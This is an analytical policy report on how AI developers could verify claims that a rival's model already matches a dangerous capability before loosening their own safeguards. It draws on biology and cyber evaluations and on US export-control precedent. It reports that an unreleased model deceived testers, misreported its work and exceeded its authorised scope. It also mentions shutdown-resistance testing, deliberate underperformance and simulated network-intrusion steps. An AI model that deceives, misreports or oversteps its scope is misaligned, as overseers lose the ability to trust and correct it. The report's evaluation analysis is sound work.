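Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio's tests. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase publicly available biological capability but would not substantially advance the frontier, which contributed to its decision to release the model.

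Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival models the same extra training as gpt-oss, so they underestimated what an attacker could get out of the rivals. This strengthens OpenAI's conclusion, because with the same training the rivals would probably have closed some of the gap, and gpt-oss would have added even less.

The conclusion has other weaknesses. OpenAI's extra training data were fairly small and its scaffolds simple, so a real attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did. Some confidence intervals were several points wide, about as wide as the lead on SecureBio's tests. Most of the tests were harmless substitutes. The argument also assumes that o3 is below High, which OpenAI had judged largely from tests of the same kind. The laboratory trial offers a little independent support, because its novices could use o3, among other models, and gained no large advantage.

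### How the baseline moves

Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of open releases could raise the frontier to High or Critical without any single release making a clear jump. Suppose each new model scores four points more than the best open model before it. Every developer could truthfully call its own contribution small, but after five releases the best open model would score 20 points higher than at the start.

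Later reports show how this could happen, because gpt-oss soon became part of the baseline. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) finds that its coding model performs at or below the level of similar open models in chemistry and biology, and gpt-oss is one of the three it names. Reflection AI compared Beam with 12 open models, including gpt-oss, and rated its biological risk "Limited", which it defines as not materially expanding the threats relative to comparable open-weight models. The rating therefore doesn't measure how dangerous those models already are.

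Beam scored well below the best open models on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, so its release probably did not raise the frontier on that test. But the next developer can now compare its model with Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max, which scored about 59 percent. If developers compare their models only with the latest open releases, the baseline can rise as those releases improve. OpenAI guards against this by using a fixed 2021 baseline.

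*An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5* (2026) found that Moonshot's open-weight model had dual-use capabilities (those useful for both ordinary science and weapons work) similar to those of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. This is more worrying than Reflection AI's finding, because it compares an open-weight model with strong closed models and not just with other open ones. But the evaluation didn't test novices working with the models, so it is good evidence that the three models have similar knowledge and much weaker evidence that any of them would help a beginner cross a weapons threshold.

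### What governments have tested

Government testers could in principle run the tests that companies can't publish, but they have published little about the biological capabilities of open-weight models. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI covered only cyber capabilities.

CAISI's July 2026 report on GLM-5.2 included a private set of sensitive biology questions. GLM-5.2 answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models CAISI tested, but fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI measured detail by counting the relevant keywords in each answer, and it says the benchmark "assesses compliance and detail, not accuracy". An answer with the right terms and a critical error could therefore score as well as a correct one.

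The test therefore measures safeguards. Under OpenAI's competitor clause, its results would help show that Z.ai's protections are weaker than OpenAI's, but they could not show that GLM-5.2 has High capability in biology. The rest of the report doesn't show this either, because its science tests cover biology only as part of general scientific knowledge and reasoning. Readers could easily mistake a headline that GLM-5.2 "answers more dangerous biology questions" for evidence that the model knows how to do dangerous biology.

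CAISI also treats the results as a lower bound on misuse, because it tried only prompts and left the model's refusals in place.

Governments may also hold results they haven't released. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security in August 2026 that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results stayed inside the government for months while the Commerce Department's leaders hesitated. The official was not writing about biology in particular, but the delay shows that hazardous content is not the only reason government results go unreleased.

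### Why the tests stay unpublished

Testers keep biology questions private partly because, as in programming, a model can train on anything public. The participants who found test questions online show that people can cheat in the same way. But a biology test can also be dangerous in itself, because a good question about weapons work identifies a step where beginners fail, and its answer key explains how to get past it.

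Cyber testers can publish a task once developers have fixed the flaw it uses, as with ExploitBench. A hazardous biology question may have to stay secret permanently, because a pathogen can't be fixed the way software can.

Secrecy limits what an outsider can verify about a parity claim:

- Whether the questions concern the steps that actually stop novices, or only general biology that is easier to ask about.
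- Whether the marking was right, especially where another AI model did it.
- Which questions each model got right, which a paired comparison needs.
- Whether a model's developer had seen the questions, or similar ones, during training.

As with PortBench, a company that disputes its model's score can't rerun the test to check, for example, whether the tester counted refusals as wrong answers.

SecureBio's tests reduce the problem somewhat, because several companies use them. OpenAI ran them on gpt-oss with SecureBio's help, and Meta, Reflection AI, and Zhang and colleagues used some of the same ones. When an outside body writes the questions and supplies the expert scores, a developer can't design the test to suit its own model. However, Reflection AI ran the tests itself on Beam and rival models, so outsiders still have to trust its settings and marking.

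## What can outsiders establish about a closed or unreleased model?

Anyone with enough hardware can download an open-weight model such as Beam and repeat a tester's work, unless the test questions are secret. Outsiders can't do this with a closed model. Its developer decides which version they may use, which safeguards stay on and often what testers may publish, so how much they can learn depends largely on the developer.

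### What each kind of access allows

| Access | What a tester can do | What the tester can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Send any request a customer could send, with every safeguard on | What customers can get out of the model |
| Interface with safeguards relaxed | Run the same tests without classifiers; trained refusals usually remain | Something close to the model's full ability, in the tester's own set-up |
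| Early access under contract | Test a version before release, sometimes with safeguards relaxed | The ability of that version, which may not be the one released |
| None | Read what the developer, its staff and the press make public | That the model exists, and what its developer chose to disclose |

A tester with only the public interface measures the model and its safeguards together. Suppose a tester gives a closed model 70 hacking tasks, classifiers block 28 of them, and the model solves 30 of the other 42. Without the classifiers, it might have solved anywhere from 30 to 58 tasks, or 43 to 83 percent. The success rate on the unblocked tasks is 71 percent, but using that figure for all 70 tasks assumes the blocked ones were no harder than the rest. They were probably harder, because classifiers are meant to stop the most dangerous requests. A developer that wants to loosen its own safeguards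 should use the demonstrated 43 percent.

Testing a model with relaxed safeguards removes most of this uncertainty, but developers allow this mainly for government institutes and contracted testers. A competitor may not even be able to buy access to the ordinary version. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to roughly 50 companies, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

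A closed model can also change while its name stays the same. A tester can partly guard against this by recording the date and exact model identifier, and by repeating a few fixed tasks at the start and end of testing. If the results shift, either the model or its safeguards have changed, but the tester can't tell which.

According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, some contracts can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. An evaluator might therefore have a result that would settle a parity claim but be unable to release it. Published results may also be a biased sample, and the direction of the bias is hard to guess because a developer may want to hide a dangerous ability from regulators or advertise it to customers.

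### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on the same network

The best-documented comparison of two closed rivals comes from AISI. In April and May 2026, it published results for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated company network. It later tested GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 on the same network.

According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the model has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. To reach it, the model scouts the network, exploits flaws, steals credentials, moves from machine to machine and reverse-engineers software. The task's 32 steps are grouped into nine milestones. The model repeatedly reasons, runs a command and reads the result, using the tools of Kali Linux, an operating system for security testing. When the history grows too long, the scaffold condenses it so that the run can continue.

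The table combines the results in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model at one point in its development. Cooling Tower, a second simulated network, includes industrial control systems. The last column gives the true success rates on The Last Ones that are reasonably compatible with the results of ten runs.

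| Version | The Last Ones, full completions | Cooling Tower, full completions | 95% interval for the true rate on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | None | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | None | 7% to 65% |

One tester ran every model on the same network with a limit of 100 million tokens per run, so neither company could choose the test or favor its own model. Each version finished the attack at least three times, so a single lucky run can't explain the result. Both companies' models can take over a small, undefended network once someone gives them access.

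If a policy set its threshold at that level, both companies would have crossed it, and it would not matter whose model was better. Verifying that two models are both past a threshold is much easier than verifying that they are equal. But OpenAI's High threshold mentions reasonably well-defended targets, and AISI said it could not be sure that Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

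Ten runs of each model provide little evidence about which is stronger. The first Mythos checkpoint and GPT-5.5 had identical scores, but the 90 percent interval for the difference between them is about −34 to +34 points. If both models' true success rates were near 30 percent, a tester would need about 114 runs of each just to fit the interval inside a 10-point equivalence margin.

Cost is a minor obstacle to repeated testing. AISI estimated that a run of this length cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, and The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview could cost five times as much as an Opus model. At those prices, 114 runs would cost less than $50,000. But they would still test only one network, so a tester would learn more by spending part of the money on new networks.

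The newer checkpoint's lead over GPT-5.5 is also uncertain. If the two were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as six completions to three about 37 percent of the time. Adding the Cooling Tower runs gives nine completions of 20 against three of 20, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about 8 percent of the time. Combining the runs is crude because the networks differ.

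The token limit may also hide a difference between the two models. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached 100 million tokens, and expected it to do better with a larger budget. GPT-5.5 might gain more or less than Mythos Preview from the same increase.

Other tests give better grounds for ranking the newer checkpoint first. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about 15 cyber benchmarks into one index. On that index, the newer checkpoint was about seven months ahead of the trend (90 percent interval: three to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was three months ahead (one to five). The early checkpoint was very close to GPT-5.5.

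Epoch AI concludes that people who called the two models equally capable weren't necessarily wrong, because some of them relied on tests of the early checkpoint. Others used tests on which both models scored near the maximum, so the results can't distinguish them.

Epoch AI says Anthropic's partners received the stronger checkpoint on 7 April, the day of the announcement. AISI's first report came out later but described a weaker checkpoint than the one already in use. Anyone who cited that report to show that GPT-5.5 had caught up with Mythos Preview was comparing GPT-5.5 with a version the partners did not have.

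A smaller doubt is which OpenAI model the chart shows. AISI calls it GPT-5.5, while The Decoder's caption for the same chart says GPT-5.5-Cyber, a separate version. The caption may be wrong. But two versions of one company's model can differ as much as two companies' models do, so a parity claim needs to specify the exact version of both models.

XBOW, a private security firm with access to both models, also put Mythos Preview ahead. The Decoder reports that XBOW tested Mythos Preview with a team of ten experts. On XBOW's chart, the odds that the model would find a vulnerability were about 11 to 1, against roughly 7.5 to 1 for GPT-5.5. Those odds correspond to success rates of about 92 and 88 percent, a smaller gap than the odds suggest. XBOW added that giving GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results for less money. Outsiders can't easily weigh this evidence, because the benchmark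 is internal and Epoch AI was unable to confirm further details.

If OpenAI had argued in May 2026 that releasing GPT-5.5 added little risk because Mythos Preview already existed, AISI's results would have been good evidence about capability. Doubt over which model was stronger would have mattered little, since a stronger Mythos Preview would only have helped the argument. The argument would have been weaker on availability, because only about 50 companies could use Mythos Preview. Releasing GPT-5.5 to the public without strong safeguards would have given the ability to many more people.

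### Models that outsiders can't run

Competitors can learn little about a model that is never released. Developers normally publish a system card, the most detailed public source on a model's capabilities, when they release the model, so a shelved model usually lacks one. OpenAI, for example, shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in late September 2026, before a planned October release.

*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also tended to act beyond the tasks it was authorised to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and telling users what work it had done.

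Jain's statement is fairly reliable evidence of the fault it describes. A named official with direct knowledge admitted a fault in her company's product, and the company gave up a planned release. But the statement contains no test score, and a competitor can't learn from it whether GPT-6.1 Astra was better at cyberattacks or biology than GPT-6 Astra, because a model can fail on obedience without being any more capable than the last one.

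Several articles about the same model may also rely on one source. In November, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) used nearly the same words as Jain's article to give OpenAI's reason for holding the model back. A competitor that treated the two articles as separate confirmation would be counting OpenAI's account twice.

Outsiders can make a reasonable guess about a model's capabilities from neighboring releases. OpenAI had already designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, and AISI reported in December that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the releases before and after GPT-6.1 Astra, had both broken into a hardened test network. GPT-6.1 Astra could probably have done so too. But successive versions can differ in training and don't always improve at everything, so this inference would not amount to the rigorous confirmation that OpenAI's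 own policy requires.

Staff who speak without permission might reveal more, but there are fewer of them to rely on. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni says that former colleagues are afraid to speak. Those who still do may mostly be people with a grievance or a strong cause, and a competitor can rarely check whether they are telling the truth.

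Published policies also cover unreleased models only partly. OpenAI applies its Frontier Governance Framework, its compliance document for California and the EU, to models it has deployed externally. It covers internal models only in some cases, for risks that come from a model getting around oversight. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed, but only for risks related to misalignment or automated research. A competitor should therefore hear about an unreleased Anthropic model that could replace Anthropic's researchers, but might not hear about one that was very good only at hacking.

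Testing a model at release is too late for some of these risks. Apollo Research points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development, so tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught it. Apollo has an interest in recommending embedded evaluation because it would like to do that work, but the timing of the break-in is not in dispute.

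### Channels for a checked result

A competitor that can't test a closed model might still rely on someone who can. The table lists the main channels as of the end of 2026.

| Channel | Who sees the result | Can a rival rely on it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic testing each other's models (2025) | Both companies; they published their findings | Only on how the models of that time behaved |
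| Government institutes | The institute and usually the developer; the public sees what the institute releases | Yes, for the version tested |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Members perhaps; nobody else can check |
| California's law | The public sees a summary at release; a state office sees summaries about internal use | On the summary, with some legal backing |
| New York's law | Nobody until it takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Not yet |
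| EU Code of Practice | The European Commission's AI Office; the public sees a summary at most | Only on the summary |
| Embedded evaluators | The evaluator and the developer; the public sees a report, possibly redacted | On one company's models, not yet on a comparison |

OpenAI and Anthropic are the only rivals covered here that opened their models to each other. In summer 2025, each ran some of its own safety tests on the other's released models, with some external safeguards relaxed, and they published the findings that August. They mostly tested what the models were inclined to do, such as flatter users, go along with misuse or resist shutdown, which doesn't measure whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. The exercise did show that two competitors can give each other relaxed access without much trouble, and they could have used the same arrangement to run a set of hacking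 tasks. No similar exchange on dangerous capabilities seems to have followed.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025, its members, all American companies, agreed to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. A member could in principle warn the others that its new model had crossed a threshold. But the exchanges are private, so if a developer cited one to justify weaker safeguards, the public would have to take its word. The agreement did not cover the Chinese developers whose open-weight models are the strongest argument for a competitor clause.

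Legally required disclosures have an advantage over voluntary statements because a company can be penalized for false ones. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessment with each new frontier model, and forbids materially false statements about those risks. Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. These internal-use summaries would be very useful to a rival, but they are exempt from public-records requests.

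A rival also has to check the legal definitions. OpenAI counts a risk as systemic under these rules if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Its Preparedness Framework concerns far more severe harm, so a company could truthfully disclose a catastrophic risk in California from a model well short of its own thresholds. The capability tiers match better. Tier 2 and Tier 3 for cyberattacks closely follow the wording of High and Critical in the Preparedness Framework, so a disclosure that named a tier would be easier to compare.

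Embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's, could eventually supply what the other channels lack. Anthropic's chief executive proposed this arrangement in September 2026, and OpenAI's quickly endorsed it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, announced that a team from METR had begun receiving this access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture are also evaluators.

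OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had pledged.

It is still unclear how freely outside evaluators can publish. Reuters reports that as recently as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control. Anthropic has since said that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI says it redacts confidential information without seeking approval over the full text, and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

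Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific claims and report publicly. Apollo designed this approach for the risk that a model secretly works against its developer, but it would also work well for testing a parity claim, such as "our model is no better at writing exploits than our rival's."

An evaluator inside one company can check only half of a claim that compares its model with a rival's. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it is better placed than any company to run the same tests on both companies' models, including some unreleased ones. The obstacle is the companies' fear that evaluators will carry secrets to a competitor. Reuters reports that the measures under discussion include a rule barring an evaluator embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same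 time. If the rule applied to whole organisations, METR would have to choose between the two companies. If it applied only to individuals, separate METR teams could still run the same tests at each company and compare the scores, provided both contracts let them share the results.

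## What evidence should be required before obligations change?

US export law already deals with a similar question. American companies need a licence to export certain products with military uses. If a foreign company sells an equivalent product, American companies lose sales because of the licence requirement, but buyers can still get the product. The "foreign availability" rules in Part 768 of the Export Administration Regulations let the government lift a control in that situation. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these rules.

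A developer that uses a competitor clause makes the same argument about its safeguards. Part 768 specifies what a claimant has to prove, what evidence it can use and who decides. OpenAI's section 4.3 calls for rigorous confirmation but doesn't explain what would count as confirmation.

### How export law decides that a product is already available

BIS's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria* lists four criteria, all of which an item must meet. The last column of the table gives the closest counterpart to each criterion for an AI model. These counterparts are analogies and have no legal standing.

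| Criterion | What the export rules require | Counterpart for a rival's AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Available in fact | The country makes the item or can get it from a third country | Would-be attackers can obtain the model and run it |
| Non-US source | The supplier is outside US jurisdiction | The model does not come from the developer that cites it |
| Sufficient quantity | Enough supply to make the US control ineffective | Enough access for the people whose misuse the threshold concerns |
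| Comparable quality | The item meets the control's specification and is alike in function, performance and anything else relevant to the control's purpose | The model can do what the threshold describes |

The definitions close some loopholes. For countries outside a list that includes China and Russia, an item ordinarily doesn't count as available if buyers need a licence from a government that cooperates with US export controls. By the same reasoning, Mythos Preview was not available to attackers in spring 2026, when only about 50 companies could use it.

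The source criterion would stop a developer from publishing its own weights and then citing the copies as proof that the danger is already public. A model that a rival distilled from the developer's own is a harder case, because the public has the capability but the developer's weak controls helped make it available.

Comparable quality includes any attribute relevant to the purpose of the control. A foreign machine could match an American one on most specifications and still fall short on the feature that justified the control. Similarly, a rival's model that matches on science questions has not been shown to cross a threshold for cyberattacks.

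To show BIS that a foreign item is available, a claimant can submit advertisements, sales receipts, contracts, shipping documents or an eyewitness report of the item in use. To show comparable quality, it can submit a sample of the item, a statement from a user, or a comparison by a recognised expert or independent laboratory. Most claimants need several kinds of evidence for each criterion.

Anyone can file a claim. BIS opens an assessment once it has enough evidence that foreign availability may exist, and it publishes a notice. It then asks the Defense and State Departments, the intelligence agencies and industry for information, and recommends a decision to the Secretary of Commerce. For claims from outside the government, the Secretary has four months to decide, and the result must go to the Federal Register, the government's official journal, within five months.

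The President can keep a control in place despite foreign availability if lifting it would harm national security. The override lasts six months and can be extended by up to 12 more, during which the government has to negotiate with the supplying country to end the supply. If the talks fail, BIS lifts the control. A developer could similarly press a careless rival to add safeguards before loosening its own.

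The rules also guard against gradual erosion. When an exporter appeals against a refused licence, the Secretary can approve that one sale unless it would itself defeat the control. BIS adds that the procedure must not be used to supply a country in small amounts that would together defeat the control. OpenAI's researchers saw the same danger in a long series of slightly better open releases.

### The etching equipment case

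On 16 July 2014, the industry association SEMI told the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that Chinese companies could already buy Chinese-made plasma etching equipment, which cuts fine patterns into computer chips. American companies needed a licence to sell similar machines to China. SEMI's members stood to gain if the control ended, much as an AI developer stands to gain from looser safeguards.

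BIS opened an assessment on 8 September with a notice that defined the equipment precisely, for example as able to make features of 65 nanometres or less, and asked for public comments. Officials from several agencies met, and exporters sent in information. BIS staff also visited a company in China that made the equipment and a factory there that used a Chinese-made machine. On 9 February, the Under Secretary for Industry and Security announced in the Federal Register (2015) that all four criteria were met.

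The control did not end that day, because it implemented an international agreement, the Wassenaar Arrangement. BIS had to propose, through the State Department, that the members remove the equipment from their list. Because of its assessment, BIS later issued a rule that made the equipment eligible for an existing licence exception.

BIS treated SEMI's claim as a reason to investigate and then went to see the machines. For an AI model, the equivalent of a factory visit is to run the model. The case is a limited precedent because it is the only one that BIS lists on its page about the programme. Part 768 also excludes encryption products that the government moved off its munitions list under a 1996 order. Encryption software, like model weights, is easy to copy, so cases involving it might have been the most instructive.

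### A rule that compared AI models by training compute

In January 2025, BIS applied a related idea to AI models. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models to any country. Open-weight models needed no licence. The requirement started at 10^26 computational operations in training, according to *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie. BIS had decided that the number of these operations, known as training compute, was a reasonable proxy for a model's performance.

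One exemption from the BIS export control on AI models worked much like a competitor clause. According to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), the control did not cover closed models less powerful than the most powerful model with published weights, with power measured by training compute. The exemption mattered because BIS would normally have approved licences for 18 allied destinations and refused them everywhere else, according to the National Law Review.

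If a company had published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, the control would immediately have stopped covering every closed model trained with fewer, without an application, tests or a finding. The same result under Part 768 would have taken months.

Unlike test scores, training compute doesn't depend on whether a model has seen the questions, whether it deliberately underperforms, or how much effort the testers make. But it is a poor guide to any one dangerous ability. Moonshot reports that its Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose training left out cyber-related data, did worse at hacking than a similar version trained with that data. A rule that compared only compute would probably have treated the two as equals. Compute is also hard to check when a developer doesn't publish it.

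*The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the control "largely symbolic" because of its exemptions. The post put the control's threshold of 10^26 operations at roughly twice the training compute of the most advanced models at the time. If that is right, the control would not have covered any existing model at first.

The exemption was never tested in practice. Two days before companies had to start complying on 15 May 2025, BIS told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule (*Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). It cited the burden on American companies and the damage to relations with dozens of countries, and made no criticism of the comparison with open-weight models.

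In February 2026, BIS sent the White House a final rule that was apparently meant to replace parts of the diffusion rule, but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In May, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the matter. Its *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found that the diffusion rule was still legally in effect even though Commerce was acting as if it were not. A developer could likewise stop following its published safeguards without withdrawing them, and outsiders who read only the policy would not notice.

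### How sure a developer should be

Neither system states how probable it must be that an equivalent product exists. Decision theory offers a standard way to work this out. Let p be the probability that the whole parity claim is true, including the rival's capability, its availability, its weak safeguards and how long these will last. A developer can make two mistakes:

- It relaxes its safeguards when the claim is false, which does harm C.
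- It holds back when the claim is true, which has a needless cost B.

The expected cost of relaxing is (1 − p)C and the expected cost of holding back is pB. Relaxing is better only if (1 − p)C < pB, which rearranges to

p > C / (B + C).

| Harm of relaxing wrongly, compared with the cost of holding back needlessly | Probability required |
|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 3 times as large | 75% |
| 9 times as large | 90% |
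| 99 times as large | 99% |

Applying this rule to competitor clauses is a suggestion that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has adopted. No one can measure B and C precisely, but a developer that writes down its estimates gives others something specific to dispute, which the phrase "rigorously confirm" does not.

The ratio of C to B should differ between obligations. Cyber classifiers block many legitimate requests from people who defend networks, so needless caution does more harm there. Few people have a legitimate need for detailed help with dangerous pathogens, and a mistake could kill thousands, so the bar for biology should be much higher. It should also be higher for steps a developer can't undo, such as publishing weights, than for steps it can, such as switching off a classifier. The think tank CNAS (2026) makes a similar point about government policy, warning that some judgments of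 dangerous capability may be wrong and that an open model which passes a badly drawn line spreads worldwide.

Developers also have a reason to choose a low ratio of C to B, because they bear much of B and the public bears most of C. A developer that set C at three times B instead of nine would lower its bar from 90 to 75 percent. Developers should therefore fix the ratio before a rival makes a claim.

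The formula also reveals an assumption in Anthropic's policy about the harm of delay. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. If "clear evidence" means 90 percent confidence, the promise lapses once there is more than a 10 percent chance that a rival is close. The formula gives a 10 percent threshold only if needless delay is nine times as bad as wrongly going ahead. Anthropic might defend that ratio by arguing that a delay could hand the lead to a careless developer. OpenAI's demand for confirmation suggests that wrongly going ahead is the worse error, although it concerns a different decision.

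### What repeated tests add

In an invented example, a developer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a rival's model has the capability, and we assume for now that the other parts of the claim are settled. The developer's tests come up positive 80 percent of the time if the model has the capability and 20 percent of the time if it doesn't. Each positive result is four times as likely if the claim is true, so it multiplies the odds by four.

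The odds start at 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43. One positive result raises them to 1.7, two to 6.9 and three to 27. As probabilities, these are 63, 87 and 96 percent. If the bar is 90 percent, the developer needs three positive results.

A negative result divides the odds by four, cancelling one positive result. Someone who reports three positives and omits one negative therefore raises the apparent probability from 87 to 96 percent. With enough tests to choose from, even a false claim can look well supported. If a model lacks the capability, ten such tests have a 32 percent chance of producing at least three positives.

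The calculation also assumes that the tests' errors are independent. Suppose instead that there is a 10 percent chance that the rival's training data contained the material all the tests draw on, and that a model trained on that material passes every test. Each test on its own still comes up positive 80 percent of the time for a capable model and 20 percent of the time for an incapable one.

| Positive results | Independent tests | 10% chance of shared contamination | Tests that always agree |
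|---|---|---|---|
| One | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| Two | 87% | 71% | 63% |
| Three | 96% | 69% | 63% |

With shared contamination, three positive results are slightly weaker evidence than two. An incapable model that has passed two tests has most likely seen the material and will almost certainly pass the next one, while a capable model that hasn't seen it can still fail. More tests from the same source therefore can't raise the probability that the model is capable to 90 percent. Adding one positive result from a test that shares nothing with the other two raises it from 71 to 91 percent.

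Several tests can share a fault if they use the same scaffold or AI grader, or if they all measure the same proxy for the capability. For example, ten sets of questions about laboratory knowledge could all indicate that a model has crossed the threshold, even if it gives a novice no practical help.

The error rates are also hard to estimate. Testers can check for false positives by testing models that everyone agrees are below the threshold, much as Fort's repaired code revealed which models raised false alarms. Checking for false negatives requires models known to be above the threshold, and there are hardly any. The result also depends on how likely the developer thought the claim was before testing. A developer that starts at 50 percent passes 90 percent after two independent positives, while one that starts at 10 percent is still at 88 percent after three.

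### A ladder of evidence

The table ranks kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest and shows what each can establish about the four parts of a parity claim. It synthesizes the cases already described and BIS's approach, and no developer or regulator has adopted it as a standard.

| Evidence | Capability | Availability | Safeguards | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rival's announcement, or press reports of it | A reason to test | A reason to check | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
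| The rival's published scores and terms of use | Results on tests the rival chose | Who may buy or download the model | Which protections the rival describes | The version and its release date |
| An outsider's repeat of the published tests | Whether the published scores are accurate | Whether an outsider can get the model and run it | Whether simple harmful requests succeed | Whether the model still gives the same results |
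| Independent tests on unpublished tasks | Ability that contamination probably can't explain | The hardware and money a user needs | Attacks on the safeguards that work repeatedly | Results before and after an update |
| Independent tests of both models, with matched effort, on tasks tied to the threshold | Whether the rival's model does what the threshold describes and the developer's is not much better | Whether the people the threshold concerns can use the model for those tasks | How both models' safeguards hold up against equally determined attacks | A date by which someone must test again |

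Announcements are the weakest evidence because companies make them whether or not they are true. Suppose a rival that has caught up would announce it 90 percent of the time, and one that hasn't would do so 60 percent of the time. An announcement would then raise the probability that the rival has caught up from 30 percent to only 39 percent. An admission of weakness from the same company deserves far more weight, because a company that had caught up would rarely make one.

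Repeating published tests isn't enough, because a model can come close to its published scores and still fall well behind on tasks its developer didn't report, as DeepSeek's V4 Pro did.

The evidence on GLM-5.3 is stronger, but OpenAI's thresholds for cyberattacks cover more than writing browser exploits. A developer that wanted to use GLM-5.3 to justify changing its obligations would still need tests of whole attacks on defended targets, run on both GLM-5.3 and its own model under the same conditions.

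All four parts of the claim also have to be true at once. If the evidence puts capability at 96 percent, and availability, safeguards and duration at 95 percent each, the whole claim is about 82 percent likely, assuming the parts are independent. For the whole claim to reach 90 percent with four equally likely parts, each part must be above 97 percent. This is much easier with an open-weight model, because availability and duration are nearly certain once many people have copies.

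### Who should judge

In the export system, the company that wants the control lifted supplies evidence but doesn't make the decision. Under section 4.3, OpenAI would do both, and the board that could overrule it is also responsible for the company's revenue.

Each possible outside judge has a weakness. Government institutes may favour their own country's industry or hold results back, and independent evaluators such as METR depend on AI companies for access to their models. The rival knows most about its own model, but it has reasons to exaggerate or hide the model's abilities.

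A workable arrangement would divide the job, as BIS does. The developer would file the claim with its evidence. An evaluator with access to both models would run the tests, under a contract that let it publish a negative finding. The rival would have a chance to point out errors. The developer's board would then decide, and would have to publish its reasons if it went against the evaluator. No company has adopted this proposal, although Apollo Research's plan for evaluators to check developers' specific claims would cover part of it.

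A government could also maintain a shared measure of the gap, so that each developer didn't have to measure it separately. In a July 2024 report on open-weight models, NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, proposed that the federal government collect evidence on the gap between open and proprietary models. The government would then compare its indicators with specified thresholds to decide when to change its approach. NTIA was considering whether to restrict open weights, but the same data could help check a parity claim.

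### What to publish and when a finding should lapse

A developer that relaxes a safeguard because of a rival should publish enough for others to find mistakes. At a minimum, that means:

- the exact version of both models, and of the policy whose threshold is at issue;
- every test it ran, including those the rival's model failed;
- the scaffold, budget and tuning for each model;
- the equivalence margin and the required probability, with the date on which it fixed them;
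- who did the testing and who paid for it;
- the date on which the finding lapses.

Findings under Part 768 do not expire automatically. BIS may review a finding if it learns that conditions have changed, and can recommend a new decision. That may be enough for factory equipment, which changes slowly, but an AI company can alter a closed model or its safeguards overnight.

The decision rule gives a rough expiry date for a claim. Suppose a claim has a 96 percent probability of being true and the bar is 90 percent. If there is a 2 percent chance each month that some part of the claim stops being true, the probability falls below the bar after a little over three months. At 5 percent a month, it falls below after about five and a half weeks. Anthropic already publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, so a retest on that schedule would be realistic for a fairly stable claim.

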